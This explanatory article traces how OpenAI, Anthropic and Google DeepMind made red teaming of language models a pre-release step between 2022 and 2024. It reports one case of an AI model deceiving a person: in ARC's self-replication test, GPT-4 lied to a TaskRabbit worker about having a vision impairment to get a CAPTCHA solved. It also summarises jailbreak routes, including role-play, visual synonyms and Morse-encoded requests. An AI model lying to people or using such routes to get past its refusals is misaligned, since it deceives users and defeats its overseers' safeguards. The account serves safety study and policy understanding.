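# How frontier AI labs made red teaming part of language model releases, 2022 to 2024

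## What red teaming means and how it became a step before release

Red teaming is a structured effort to find flaws in a system by attacking or probing it as an adversary would. In artificial intelligence, it usually means that people or other programs try to get harmful, false or otherwise unwanted output from a model so that its developer can fix the problem. Between 2022 and 2024, the companies behind the most capable language models (programs that generate text in reply to a written prompt) began red teaming their models before release and publishing some of their findings. The main companies were OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

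The name comes from Cold War military exercises in which American planners had a "red" team play the Soviet side, to expose the weak points of a plan before a real opponent did. People in computer security borrowed the idea. Their red teams break into an organisation's systems, with permission, using the methods of real intruders.

The term has a looser meaning in AI. In October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members were Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, tried to settle on a common definition. Its *What is Red Teaming?* defines red teaming as a structured process for probing AI systems and products to identify harmful capabilities, harmful outputs or threats to infrastructure. The definition doesn't mention an attacker, so it covers both a chemist who spends an afternoon asking a chatbot about nerve agents and a program that sends thousands of insults to test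 the responses. Critics later objected to that breadth.

### What the one word covers

A company can red team a model with its own staff or with outsiders. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), a white paper on the company's own practice, describes uses for both. Internal teams can start early and can work where trade secrets or legal concerns keep other people out. Outsiders bring knowledge that the company may lack, such as expertise in medicine or a region's politics. External red teaming differs from a third-party audit because the developer usually chooses, briefs and pays the outside testers. An auditor works without the developer's direction and against criteria that the developer did not set alone.

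The attacks can be manual or automated. In manual attacks, a person writes prompts and judges how bad the replies are. In automated attacks, an AI model writes the prompts, and a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) may grade the replies. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) notes that automated attackers produce far more examples than people can, but tend to repeat known tricks or invent new ones that fail.

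Red teamers can test a model before or after its developer adds mitigations, which are changes meant to reduce a risk, such as training the model to refuse a request or adding a filter. Testing before mitigations shows what the model can do, and testing after them shows whether the safeguards work. Microsoft did both with OpenAI's GPT-4, according to the Frontier Model Forum. More than 20 Microsoft specialists in law, policy, security and other fields first probed the raw model with no fixed list of risks. Later, more than 50 tested Bing Chat, the search chatbot that ran on GPT-4, in weekly rounds with mitigations in place. They started from the risks found in the first round and also found new ones.

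Neither version quite matches what the public gets. Ahmad and colleagues point out that only the released product has all the protections, including monitoring users and enforcing rules against them. The most realistic test therefore comes after people have started using the product.

Much of the behavior that testers attack in a chatbot comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI (2022) described the steps in the post that introduced ChatGPT. People rank several answers to the same prompt, the rankings train a second model to score answers, and the chatbot learns to produce answers that score well. It learns to refuse requests in the same way, because raters preferred those refusals, and users can overcome this learned tendency through their prompts.

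A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Fortune (2023) gave the example of the "grandma exploit", in which users asked a chatbot to play a grandmother telling a bedtime story about how to make a bomb.

A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its risks, the tests run on it, and the safeguards added. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 system card* (2023), for an image generator, covers red teaming by outside experts, evaluations of the main risks, and safeguards.

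### From DALL-E 2 to the white paper

OpenAI says its external red teaming began with DALL-E 2, a program that makes images from written descriptions. The company had made preliminary risk assessments for two previous models, GPT-3 and the code-writing Codex. For DALL-E 2, it went further and invited 23 external researchers to look for flaws in February 2022, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of coverage of AI failures.

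Red teamers found that they could get past the defences against sexually explicit images with what Ahmad and colleagues call visual synonyms, which describe something that looks like the forbidden subject without naming the subject itself. A filter that checks for banned words will tend to miss these. In response, OpenAI strengthened the defences before it deployed the system.

OpenAI also gave people access to DALL·E 2 gradually. *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022) reports that the preview began in April with a limited number of trusted users. By 18 May, users had made more than 3 million images, and OpenAI was about to admit up to 1,000 more people a week from its waiting list.

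The main dates from there to the white paper are these:

- February 2022: OpenAI invites outside researchers to test DALL-E 2.
- During 2022: DeepMind and Anthropic each publish research on red teaming language models.
- August 2022: OpenAI starts recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4.
- 30 November 2022: OpenAI launches ChatGPT.
- March 2023: OpenAI releases GPT-4 with a system card that summarises what the experts found.
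- 21 July 2023: The White House announces voluntary commitments by seven companies, including a promise of external red teaming.
- September 2023: OpenAI opens its Red Teaming Network, a standing pool of outside experts.
- 3 October 2023: OpenAI publishes the DALL-E 3 system card.
- 25 October 2023: The Frontier Model Forum publishes its common definition.
- 30 October 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110, which puts a definition of AI red teaming into federal policy.
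- 2024: OpenAI publishes system cards for its models GPT-4o and o1.
- 21 November 2024: OpenAI publishes the white paper, together with a study of automated red teaming.

### What the US government asked for

In July 2023, seven companies committed to letting outside experts test their systems before release. Most of them already ran internal red-teaming exercises, according to KTVZ's *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems*, but this was the first time all seven had agreed to outside testing.

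The text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight commitments, and red teaming is the first. The companies promised internal and external testing for "all major public releases of new models within scope", with help from independent experts. They agreed to give particular attention to five areas:

- biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as making weapons easier to develop
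- cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws
- the effects of connecting a model to tools and other systems, including control of physical equipment
- the capacity of a model to copy itself
- societal risks, such as bias and discrimination

The companies also committed to publishing a report for each significant new release in scope, covering their safety evaluations and the results of adversarial testing. They could leave out details of dangerous capabilities that would be irresponsible to disclose. They also promised bounties, contests or prizes for outsiders who report weaknesses, because they expected some to survive even robust red teaming.

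The scope clause weakened the commitments considerably by limiting the promises about particular models to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The text listed GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and DALL-E 2 as the models to exceed, so these promises did not cover any model already in use. If the frontier moves as new models come out, which is the natural reading of "current", they would also not cover a new model that only matched a rival's. The text also contains no minimum number of testers, no minimum length of test and no result that would stop a release. Fortune (2023) noted at the time that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

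*Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) came three months later and had legal force. It defines AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities", often under controlled conditions and in collaboration with the system's developer. Dedicated teams using adversarial methods "most often" do the work, and the flaws they look for include discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour and openings for misuse. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy observed that this definition is much broader than the usual security meaning, since the testing need not concern security or involve an attack.

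The order gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) 270 days to write red-teaming guidelines for developers. It gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies building "dual-use foundation models". These are large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security or public health, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to prevent such uses. Until Commerce set its own criteria, the reporting requirement would apply to any model that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

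Companies had to report how the model performed in red-team tests based on NIST's guidance and what they had done in response. Until that guidance existed, they had to report the results of any red teaming they had done on biological weapons, on finding and exploiting software flaws, on using software to influence real or virtual events, and on self-replication.

The section required companies to report test results to the government, but it did not separately instruct them to run the tests or require anyone to publish the results. Outsiders still had to rely on a company's system card to learn how its model had performed.

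President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than fifteen months after it was issued. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it among 78 revoked orders and memoranda. Three days later, the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) set a replacement policy, which required officials to review everything agencies had done under the old order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of American "AI dominance". Neither document mentions the companies' 2023 commitments, which the companies had said they intended to keep until regulation covered substantially the same issues.

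The government has since partly returned to its earlier position. NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) describes an order that sets up a voluntary testing framework and is not to be read as creating a mandatory licensing scheme. The Record reported that Senator Mark Warner welcomed the order but complained that the administration had revoked a Biden order that did some of the same things.

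### Did every release get it?

OpenAI says in its white paper that it has conducted external red teaming for "frontier AI model deployments" since DALL-E 2. It lists DALL-E 2, GPT-4, GPT-4V (the version of GPT-4 that accepts images), DALL-E 3, GPT-4o and o1 as releases with published red teaming. That is a fairly steady record for OpenAI's most advanced new models, but it doesn't show how regularly Anthropic or Google did the same. Sherwood News, writing while agencies were still putting the Biden order into effect, found that each company had its own approach.

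OpenAI did not mention red teaming in its launch post for ChatGPT, even though that release brought language models to the general public. The company said RLHF had substantially reduced harmful and untruthful output, mentioned a filter for some unsafe content, and invited users to report problems, with a contest offering up to $500 in credits.

OpenAI did test ChatGPT before release, though. For *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, Heaven (2023) interviewed four of the people involved for MIT Technology Review. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, recalled "some additional" red teaming in which everybody at the company sat down and tried to break the model. He added that external groups did "the same kind of thing" and that trusted users had early access. Yet in Heaven's account, the team followed the same process as for earlier models because it thought the existing bar was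 high enough. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI and later co-wrote the white paper, explained that the underlying model, GPT-3.5, was already available to software developers and also produced all the unwanted outputs that testers found.

OpenAI had little time to red team ChatGPT. The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024) reports that John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder, made the final decision to launch with two weeks of November left. Christina Kim, a researcher on the team, recalled that much of the system already existed but had not been tested for security vulnerabilities, so the team concentrated on red teaming during the sprint. By contrast, OpenAI had begun recruiting experts for GPT-4 in August and released that model the following March. ChatGPT also had no staged release like DALL-E 2's. About 50 friends and family members had tried the prototype,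 and more than a million people were using the product within five days of launch.

Many of the company's employees, including some in safety functions, did not realise that the launch had happened, according to a press account that the software developer Simon Willison quoted on his blog. This suggests that not all the safety staff took part in the decision to launch, though it does not contradict what Leike said about the testing.

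All of this comes from what people who built the product remembered afterwards. None of them said how many outside testers there were, what subjects the testers covered or gave a list of what they found, which is the kind of information a system card is meant to provide.

Users soon found plenty of jailbreaks. Rumman Chowdhury, an organiser of a public hacking event for chatbots, told Fortune in May 2023 that the repair process was "scattershot". She said people found something, it went viral, and then perhaps someone fixed it. Leike told Heaven that the team had known before the release that jailbreaking was possible. OpenAI launched anyway, judging the risk acceptable for what it called a research preview. More red teaming might have turned up more examples of jailbreaks.

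The White House commitments probably would not have changed that, even if they had existed in 2022. They applied to models more powerful than the frontier, and Leike described ChatGPT as "not a fundamentally more capable model" than what OpenAI already had. The new part was a chat window that anyone could use for free.

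## OpenAI's case that outside experts find what developers miss

OpenAI's argument for external red teaming starts from a gap in measurement. When a model gains an ability that earlier models lacked, such as speaking aloud or running code, there may be no reliable test for the harm it could do, and too little experience to know what a good test would measure. People who are free to try things can find the trouble first, and the company can build the test afterwards. In the 2024 white paper, Ahmad and colleagues give four purposes for bringing those people in from outside:

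- Finding new risks. Testers of GPT-4o, a model that listens and speaks, found that it sometimes imitated the user's own voice.
- Stress-testing mitigations, as the DALL-E 2 testers did with visual synonyms.
- Adding domain expertise. For the o1 models, which reason at length before they answer, scientists helped judge how well the models could write protocols for biological experiments.
- Independent assessment, which is meant to build trust by reducing "real or perceived conflicts of interest".

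The evidence for the first three purposes is a set of specific findings, some of which led OpenAI to change a product. The case for independence rests only on reasoning, which fits poorly with campaigns in which OpenAI picks, briefs and pays the testers. Ahmad and colleagues concede part of this in their conclusion, writing that red teaming also needs "externally specified thresholds" and some way of holding people accountable for the risks it uncovers.

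### How a campaign runs

OpenAI's staff make the first decisions about what to test, because they know how they built the model and have seen the early results. Ideally they form a hypothesis for each subject about what the risk is, who would cause it and who would be harmed. The subjects then determine which experts to invite. For GPT-4, Ahmad and colleagues say, OpenAI gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and the model's capacity to act on its own and seek power. For DALL-E 3 it gave more weight to misleading pictures and biased portrayals of people. Testers can add subjects once they start, but the staff's initial choices largely determine which kinds of expert see the model. That limits a method meant to find risks the staff would not have anticipated.

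Next, the company decides which version of the model to hand over. Each choice hides something:

| What the testers get | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Model before release, without mitigations | Reveals emerging abilities early enough to influence later training | Harder to use and less helpful, so testers may underestimate the finished model; takes separate engineering work to provide |
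| Model before release, with some mitigations | Lets testers try the refusals, and any abilities that came from later training | Safety still differs from that of the final product |
| Model before release, with protections in both the model and the surrounding system | Lets testers attack some of the filters and other outer defences too | May lack the monitoring and rule enforcement that users will face |
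| Released product | Has every protection and any connected tools | Findings arrive after the public has access |

Early access can also waste the testers' time, because a later version may fix the flaw before anyone acts on the report. Late access avoids that but leaves less time to fix flaws.

When OpenAI is looking for unknown risks, it often gives testers open-ended instructions. In more structured campaigns, it specifies the subjects to test, the kind of attacker to imagine and the format of the report. Access through an API lets testers send prompts with software, while the ordinary chat window is closer to how users will use the model. OpenAI has also built platforms that show several answers side by side, with fixed questions about each. Testers usually record the prompt, the reply, the type of problem, its severity and how they judged that severity.

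Afterwards, the staff sort the results. Some replies plainly break an existing policy. Others aren't covered by any policy, so OpenAI has to write a new one or change its view of how the model should behave. The company uses the most useful prompts as a starting point for an automated evaluation, a fixed test it can easily rerun on later versions.

OpenAI turned testers' findings about DALL-E 3 and GPT-4 into further tests. After open-ended testing of DALL-E 3 exposed gaps around misleading images, sexual content and self-harm, OpenAI used GPT-4 to generate many more prompts from the testers' originals. DALL-E 3 receives its requests through a language model, so a GPT-4 classifier checked whether that model refused each bad prompt or rewrote it into something acceptable. Testers of GPT-4 noticed that it could encode and decode text in formats such as Base64, which represents data as a string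 of ordinary characters. OpenAI then tested whether the model could encrypt or compress a message for another model to read.

Ahmad and colleagues recommend this step partly because human red teaming takes a lot of time and money. But automated evaluations mostly check for kinds of failure that somebody has already found, so developers need human testers again when a model gains a new ability.

### Who tested GPT-4

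OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and began recruiting outside experts the same month. More than 50 took part, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*. Their expertise was mainly in fairness, alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend), trust and safety, disinformation, chemistry, biological risk, cybersecurity, nuclear risk, economics, human-computer interaction, law, education and healthcare. OpenAI thanks 41 testers by name and notes that taking part did not mean they endorsed its plans for the model.

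The experts tested early versions of GPT-4. One, which OpenAI calls GPT-4-early, followed instructions but had minimal safety mitigations. Others had mitigations still in development and were forerunners of GPT-4-launch, the version released to the public. OpenAI ran its own adversarial tests on GPT-4-launch on 10 March 2023, shortly before release. It did not use the base model, the raw text predictor before any tuning, for its main comparisons because the experts had found it hard to get revealing behaviour out of it. That difficulty is the first drawback in the table above.

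OpenAI admits that its choice of testers skewed the exercise. It picked people for their research or experience, which favoured those with advanced degrees or industry careers. The testers also typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries. OpenAI thinks this probably affected how they interpreted risks and how they tested the model's politics and values. It also says its way of finding researchers probably favoured risks that academics and AI firms already worried about.

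Each expert spent only 10 to 40 hours on the model over several months, according to Murgia (2023), who interviewed more than a dozen of the testers for the Financial Times article *OpenAI's red team*. Most of those interviewed earned about $100 an hour. If those figures held for the whole group of 50 people, the testers worked 500 to 2,000 hours in total and earned at most about $200,000. That is a small sum for OpenAI, though the staff time behind the campaign may have cost much more.

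### What the GPT-4 testers found

Andrew White, a chemical engineering professor at the University of Rochester, told Murgia that he had connected GPT-4 to outside sources, including scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers. The system suggested a compound that could act as a chemical weapon and found a place to make it. OpenAI's system card includes a harmless version of the exercise that starts from a leukaemia drug.

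White's case supports the argument for experts well. A tester without his training could hardly have built the set-up, and would have struggled to tell whether the answer was dangerous or nonsense. The case also shows how much results depend on the tools connected to the model. OpenAI reports that red teamers could not get GPT-4 to engineer new biochemical substances, and the outside tools may explain why White got further.

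Other testers put the same weapons-related questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. They finished their research faster with GPT-4, in some cases by several hours and with no loss of accuracy. This comparison is more informative than a list of bad answers because it measures what the model adds to the information already available. The testers also found that many answers were vague, impractical or wrong in ways that would have hindered an attacker, and that longer answers had more mistakes. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 alone was not enough to make a weapon but could shorten the search for public information that is hard to find. The testers did not estimate how likely anyone was to use it that way.

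The cybersecurity results were milder. Contractors found that GPT-4 could explain some software flaws if the code was short enough, but it was poor at building attacks that exploited them. It wrote convincing phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money) when the tester supplied background on the target.

Several of the findings in Murgia's article concern language and culture. Roya Pakzad, who researches technology and human rights, tested the model in English and Farsi. She found a higher proportion of made-up names, numbers and events in Farsi, and stereotypes about marginalised groups even in later versions. Boru Gollo, a lawyer in Nairobi and the only African tester, said that at one point the model "acted like a white person talking to me" and gave prejudiced answers about particular groups. The article gives no error rates for Pakzad's comparison, but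 her result is consistent with OpenAI's statement, in a footnote, that it designed, built and tested its mitigations mostly in English and from a US-centric point of view. That one Farsi speaker could expose the problem is a good argument for outside testers, but it also suggests that similar problems may have gone unnoticed in languages nobody in the group spoke.

Many of those interviewed thought OpenAI had been rigorous. Lauren Kahn of the Council on Foreign Relations looked at cyberattacks on military systems and had not expected such a detailed guide from GPT-4. She and other security testers saw its answers become considerably safer during the test period. Maarten Sap, a specialist in toxic language at Carnegie Mellon University, said the company had done "a pretty darn good job" of removing overt toxicity. GPT-4 pushed back when he tried to get it to recommend conversion therapy for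 gay people, even when he posed as a religious user.

Murgia writes that the alarming findings allowed OpenAI to make sure such results would not appear in the public version. OpenAI says only that it reduced the risk in many of the areas its experts identified, and that many risks remained. The testers were still worried, chiefly about plug-ins, which OpenAI had just introduced to let ChatGPT use other companies' services. Heather Frase of Georgetown University, who tested whether GPT-4 could aid crimes, said testing had to continue after release because systems behave differently in real use. Nathan Labenz and Aviv Ovadya, whom Murgia also interviewed, later gave more critical accounts.

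### Could GPT-4 copy itself?

OpenAI gave the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an outside nonprofit, early access to GPT-4 to test whether the model could replicate autonomously, meaning acquire resources and set up copies of itself without human help.

ARC put the model inside a simple program that let it run code, reason step by step and delegate work to copies of itself. The researchers investigated whether this system, running on a cloud server with a little money and a language model account, could earn more money, copy itself and protect itself. They broke the problem into smaller tasks, such as phishing a particular person, installing an open-source language model on a new server and hiding the system's traces on its current server.

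In the best-known example, GPT-4 messaged a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block bots. The worker asked whether it was a robot. ARC had prompted the model to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should invent an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker supplied the answer. The episode shows that GPT-4 could produce a useful lie during a task, but not that it could run the whole operation. ARC found it ineffective at replicating itself.

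OpenAI acknowledges two gaps in that reassuring result. ARC could not fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of the task, and fine-tuning might have improved its performance. ARC also did not have the version that OpenAI released. The final GPT-4 could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems, and weaknesses in those areas were among the earlier versions' limitations. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to run experiments with the final model and its own fine-tuning before anyone could judge that model reliably, but this work had not been done when OpenAI released it.

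### From testers' prompts to refusals

The testers' work influenced GPT-4 partly through its training. After RLHF, the model still answered some requests it should have refused and refused some harmless ones. OpenAI used another copy of GPT-4 as a grader to correct both faults.

The grader received a reply from the model in training, sometimes with the prompt that produced it, and a multiple-choice rubric written by people. It could classify the reply as a refusal in the right style, a refusal in the wrong style (such as an evasive one), an answer with forbidden content, or a safe answer. The model earned a reward for refusing prompts that OpenAI knew to be harmful and for answering prompts that OpenAI knew to be safe.

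The red teamers wrote some of these training prompts. Most came from OpenAI's ordinary users, with their consent, and the company added artificial prompts and existing datasets. It also had its models rewrite forbidden requests into similar but acceptable ones, so that GPT-4 would learn to tell the two apart.

OpenAI reports that GPT-4 responds to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5, but red teaming does not account for all of that reduction. The figure compares two different models, so it includes any benefit from GPT-4's greater ability to follow instructions. It also includes the effects of RLHF, the grader and further training on the work of paid labellers who tried to get round the refusals. OpenAI attributes the reduction to the combination. To isolate the experts' share, the company would have to train a second GPT-4 without their prompts or advice and compare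 the two. That share could be larger than one would expect from the number of prompts, because the experts also helped OpenAI decide which tests to build and which mitigations worked best.

Some jailbreaks still worked on the released model, and the card includes examples. In the copy now on OpenAI's site, at least one passage dates from after March 2023, since it mentions DALL-E 3. In some circumstances, GPT-4 would send DALL-E 3 image requests written in Morse code that it refused in plain English. OpenAI thanks Shane Jones, a software engineer who is not on the list of GPT-4 testers, for being the first to identify this publicly.

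### A standing network, and GPT-4o

OpenAI announced its Red Teaming Network in September 2023 to replace one-off recruitment before major launches with a pool of experts it could call on throughout development. The call for applicants named about two dozen fields, from chemistry and cybersecurity to child safety, anthropology, linguistics and steganography (hiding messages inside other material). OpenAI prioritised geographic variety, favoured multilingual applicants and did not require experience with AI. These choices addressed some of OpenAI's own criticisms of its GPT-4 group.

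Members could contribute as little as 5 to 10 hours a year. OpenAI would choose who joined each project, pay them for their work, and have them sign non-disclosure agreements. Members could still publish their other research, but their red-teaming findings could stay confidential indefinitely. OpenAI said it had published many such findings in system cards and blog posts. It called the network a complement to third-party audits.

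Ahmad and colleagues point out that testers often have research or business interests of their own, so early access may give them an unfair lead over people who have to wait for the release. Payment and confidentiality do not remove this side effect. The network's criteria included having no conflicts of interest, which a leading expert in a small field may find hard to meet.

For GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI used more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries, who together spoke 45 languages. The group was about twice the size of the one for GPT-4 and, judging by those figures, much less tied to the English-speaking world. GPT-4o handles speech, and OpenAI used the testers' range of voices and accents to build evaluations of whether the model performed and refused requests consistently for different speakers.

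The unintended voice imitation was an unusual failure because it could happen without anyone attacking the model. It could assist fraud or impersonation, but it was a product defect even without harmful intent, since GPT-4o was supposed to keep to its preset voices. OpenAI used the test data to build safeguards and an evaluation that detects when the output departs from the approved voice. Of the published cases, this one probably fits the company's argument best, because it involved a new ability and a problem with no established benchmark, and it led to a repeatable test.

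### The same cycle in 2026

OpenAI still works this way, with more automation. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes internal and external jailbreak testing followed by repairs. OpenAI also retried jailbreaks from earlier testing periods to check that past fixes still worked on the new model, and ran new automated red teaming with its latest in-house attack models. It then compared GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on difficult requests taken from real use and from human red teaming, and found the new model's responses safer.

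OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on a set of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got past the model's own refusals, and an attacker can keep trying.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which accompanied the release of GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, covers the model's biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement capabilities. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, examined the biological capabilities before release and published its own *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). SecureBio had access from 26 October, gave OpenAI preliminary findings four days later and received updated launch candidates on 6 November. In this respect it was better placed than ARC, which never had the final version of GPT-4.

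SecureBio tested several configurations of the same model, including one with the outer biological filters switched off and an unreleased one with no biological safeguards. With only the filters off, an early variant rarely refused requests for help in evading screening, although earlier models had refused more often under the same condition. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new variant that refused every request in the test. The variants with full production safeguards had always refused, so testing only the finished product would not have revealed the weakness.

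## Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's case for measured and repeatable testing

An expert who gets dangerous advice out of a model has shown that the failure can happen, but not how often it happens or whether the next model is safer. Finding that out requires many attempts made under the same conditions and scored the same way. DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) and Anthropic each published an experiment of this kind in 2022.

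### DeepMind's automated attacker

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez, Huang and colleagues had one language model write test questions for another. They gave the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft took down after users got it to send racist tweets to more than 50,000 followers. Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but overlooked the kind these users tried. The cost of paying people to write tests by hand limits how many such oversights those tests can catch.

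The target was a chatbot running on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The loop had three steps:

1. Gopher, acting as the attacker, received the heading "List of questions to ask someone" and continued the list. The researchers repeated this until they had 500,000 different questions.
2. The chatbot answered each question.
3. A classifier, made from a smaller version of Gopher, judged whether each answer was offensive.

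The classifier flagged 3.7% of the answers, or 18,444.

Perez and colleagues then trained the attacker by rewarding it for drawing offensive answers. The most aggressive version succeeded more than 40% of the time, but it mostly exploited one weakness, with 78% of its questions containing the word "invisible", as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?" A version with a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model wrote questions about as varied and as difficult as those of paid human attackers.

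The chatbot was the same throughout, so the jump from 3.7% to 40% came entirely from changes in the attacker. A failure rate therefore means little without the questions used to measure it. Two companies that each report a low rate on their own tests haven't shown that their models are equally safe.

The results also depend on the classifier, since any harm it misses isn't counted. Perez and colleagues trained theirs on conversations in which people had deliberately attacked chatbots, so the automated method still relied on earlier human red teaming. Its great advantage was that the researchers could test for a new kind of problem quickly, usually after adjusting the attacker's prompt for a few minutes. They found the chatbot repeating private training data, giving out real phone numbers as its own and discussing some groups of people more offensively than others. They recommended the method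 as a complement to manual testing.

### Anthropic's 38,961 attacks

Anthropic kept human attackers but gave them all the same task. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, mostly through Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and collected 38,961 attacks. Each worker talked to an assistant and tried to make it say harmful things, without knowing which model was answering. The worker picked the more harmful of two replies at every turn and rated the attack's success from 0 to 4 at the end.

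The models came in three sizes, with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters, and four types:

- a plain language model, with one example conversation to make it act as an assistant
- a prompted model, with 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation
- a model with rejection sampling, which wrote 16 replies and showed the worker the two that a scoring model rated least harmful
- an RLHF model, trained to write replies that the scoring model rated highly

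Anthropic trained the scoring model on the workers' choices between pairs of replies, so the attacks helped to build the defences as well as measure them.

The RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, while the other types showed no trend with size. The rejection sampling models were the hardest to attack overall, partly because they tended to avoid answering. The prompted models did no better than the plain ones. Anthropic's earlier tests with fixed prompts had suggested that this kind of prompting worked well, but live attackers found a weakness that those tests had missed.

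The finding about RLHF is less solid than it looks because it relies on the scoring model, and RLHF had trained the chatbots to score well on that kind of model. The workers' own ratings of their success showed no clear trend with size. People also disagreed about what counted as success. When reviewers rated 1,000 of the attacks again, their agreement was 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is roughly chance. Reducing the ratings to success or failure raised agreement to 0.49.

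Ganguli and colleagues reported several other problems. About 50 workers produced some 80% of the attacks, and some of them wrote near-copies from a template to earn more per hour. It was unclear whether the workers knew enough chemistry to tell a working recipe from a bad one. Anthropic's own staff had also found successful role-play attacks that did not appear in the data.

Anthropic still released the dataset, after its researchers weighed the risks of bad press and of someone training a deliberately harmful model on the data. Few academic groups could have afforded to produce it, since the crowdworkers alone cost at least $60,000, and engineering and computing raised the total at least tenfold. The researchers wrote that most organisations have strong incentives not to share such findings, and that they would have preferred to decide in a neutral forum rather than alone. According to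 Anthropic's *Red teaming and model evaluations*, one of the red-teaming datasets the company made freely available has been downloaded hundreds of thousands of times.

### Frontier threats and what Anthropic kept back

Crowdworkers could not assess biological weapons, so Anthropic turned to specialists. *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), published five days after the White House commitments, reports that Anthropic spent more than 150 hours over six months working with leading biosecurity experts. The experts first worked out which information would be dangerous, how someone would have to combine it, and how accurate and frequent the model's answers would need to be. They then learned to jailbreak the model through a secure interface without the monitoring that ordinary users face. Anthropic turned their knowledge into repeatable quantitative evaluations.

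Anthropic concluded that current models could sometimes produce accurate, useful, expert-level knowledge. They did so infrequently in most of the areas the experts studied, but not in all. Larger models seemed more capable, and access to tools would probably help them further. A model without mitigations could speed up an attacker who otherwise had only the internet. The company thought this effect was probably small but growing quickly, and that the danger could become real within two or three years. It also reported that classifier-based filters and changes to training substantially reduced the risk, and that it had applied both to its public model.

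Anthropic published no prompts, replies or scores because it considered the details highly sensitive. It briefed governments and other labs instead. Sensitivity is a good reason to withhold dangerous instructions, but it doesn't obviously justify the post's omission of the number of experts. Readers can't check Anthropic's "likely small" assessment from what it published. Anthropic did propose to keep measuring how much a model speeds up work compared with a search engine, as GPT-4's testers had done.

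Anthropic also called for new, impartial third parties to run national security evaluations, with safeguards for handling secret material. This is the company's best answer to the problem its secrecy creates, because an outside body could see the evidence and vouch for the conclusion without publishing either.

### Making release depend on the result

Two months after the White House commitments, Anthropic (2023) promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy that test results could stop the release of its most dangerous future models.

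The policy sorts models into AI safety levels (ASLs), loosely based on the American biosafety levels for laboratories. Anthropic placed Claude 2 at ASL-2, for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but not reliably enough to matter. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help. Anthropic's examples of catastrophe were thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

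Red teaming happens at two points. To decide a model's safety level, testers assess what it can do at its most capable, because someone who stole it could remove its refusals for less than 1% of the cost of training. To decide whether an ASL-3 model can be released, they attack it with its safeguards in place. The model passes only if "world-class experts" try hard and still can't get information that would significantly enable catastrophic misuse. Anthropic expected this to take many dozens of hours for each subject area, and perhaps controlled trials comparing people with and without the model. If customers can fine-tune the model, the experts must be allowed to as well.

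Anthropic also said it would evaluate its models every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better training methods. It would set the warning thresholds low enough to leave a sixfold margin. If a model crossed one before the matching security was ready, Anthropic would pause training.

In the post announcing the policy, Anthropic contrasted this standard with "merely a commitment to perform red-teaming". The contrast is fair, because a company can keep a promise to test while testing badly or ignoring the results, whereas under this standard a bad result is supposed to delay the product. But Anthropic picked the experts, decided what "significantly" meant and could amend the policy with its board's approval, which it has done several times. The April 2026 version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), includes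 a section on external review that covers the choice of reviewers, their access and what their reviews contain.

### The June 2024 call for standards

By mid-2024 Anthropic was using a wide mix of red teaming methods, which it described in the post *Challenges in red teaming AI systems*. *Anthropic calls for AI red teaming to be standardized* (Lazzaro, 2024) and VentureBeat both reported its four groups of methods. The table also includes a weakness of automated testing from DeepMind's experiment.

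| Method | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Experts in a particular field | Depth, since specialists notice subtle problems that others miss | Hard to scale and narrow; often turns up isolated failures that reveal little about ordinary use |
| Language models attacking language models | Quick to repeat across many risks | Can settle on one trick, as Perez and colleagues found |
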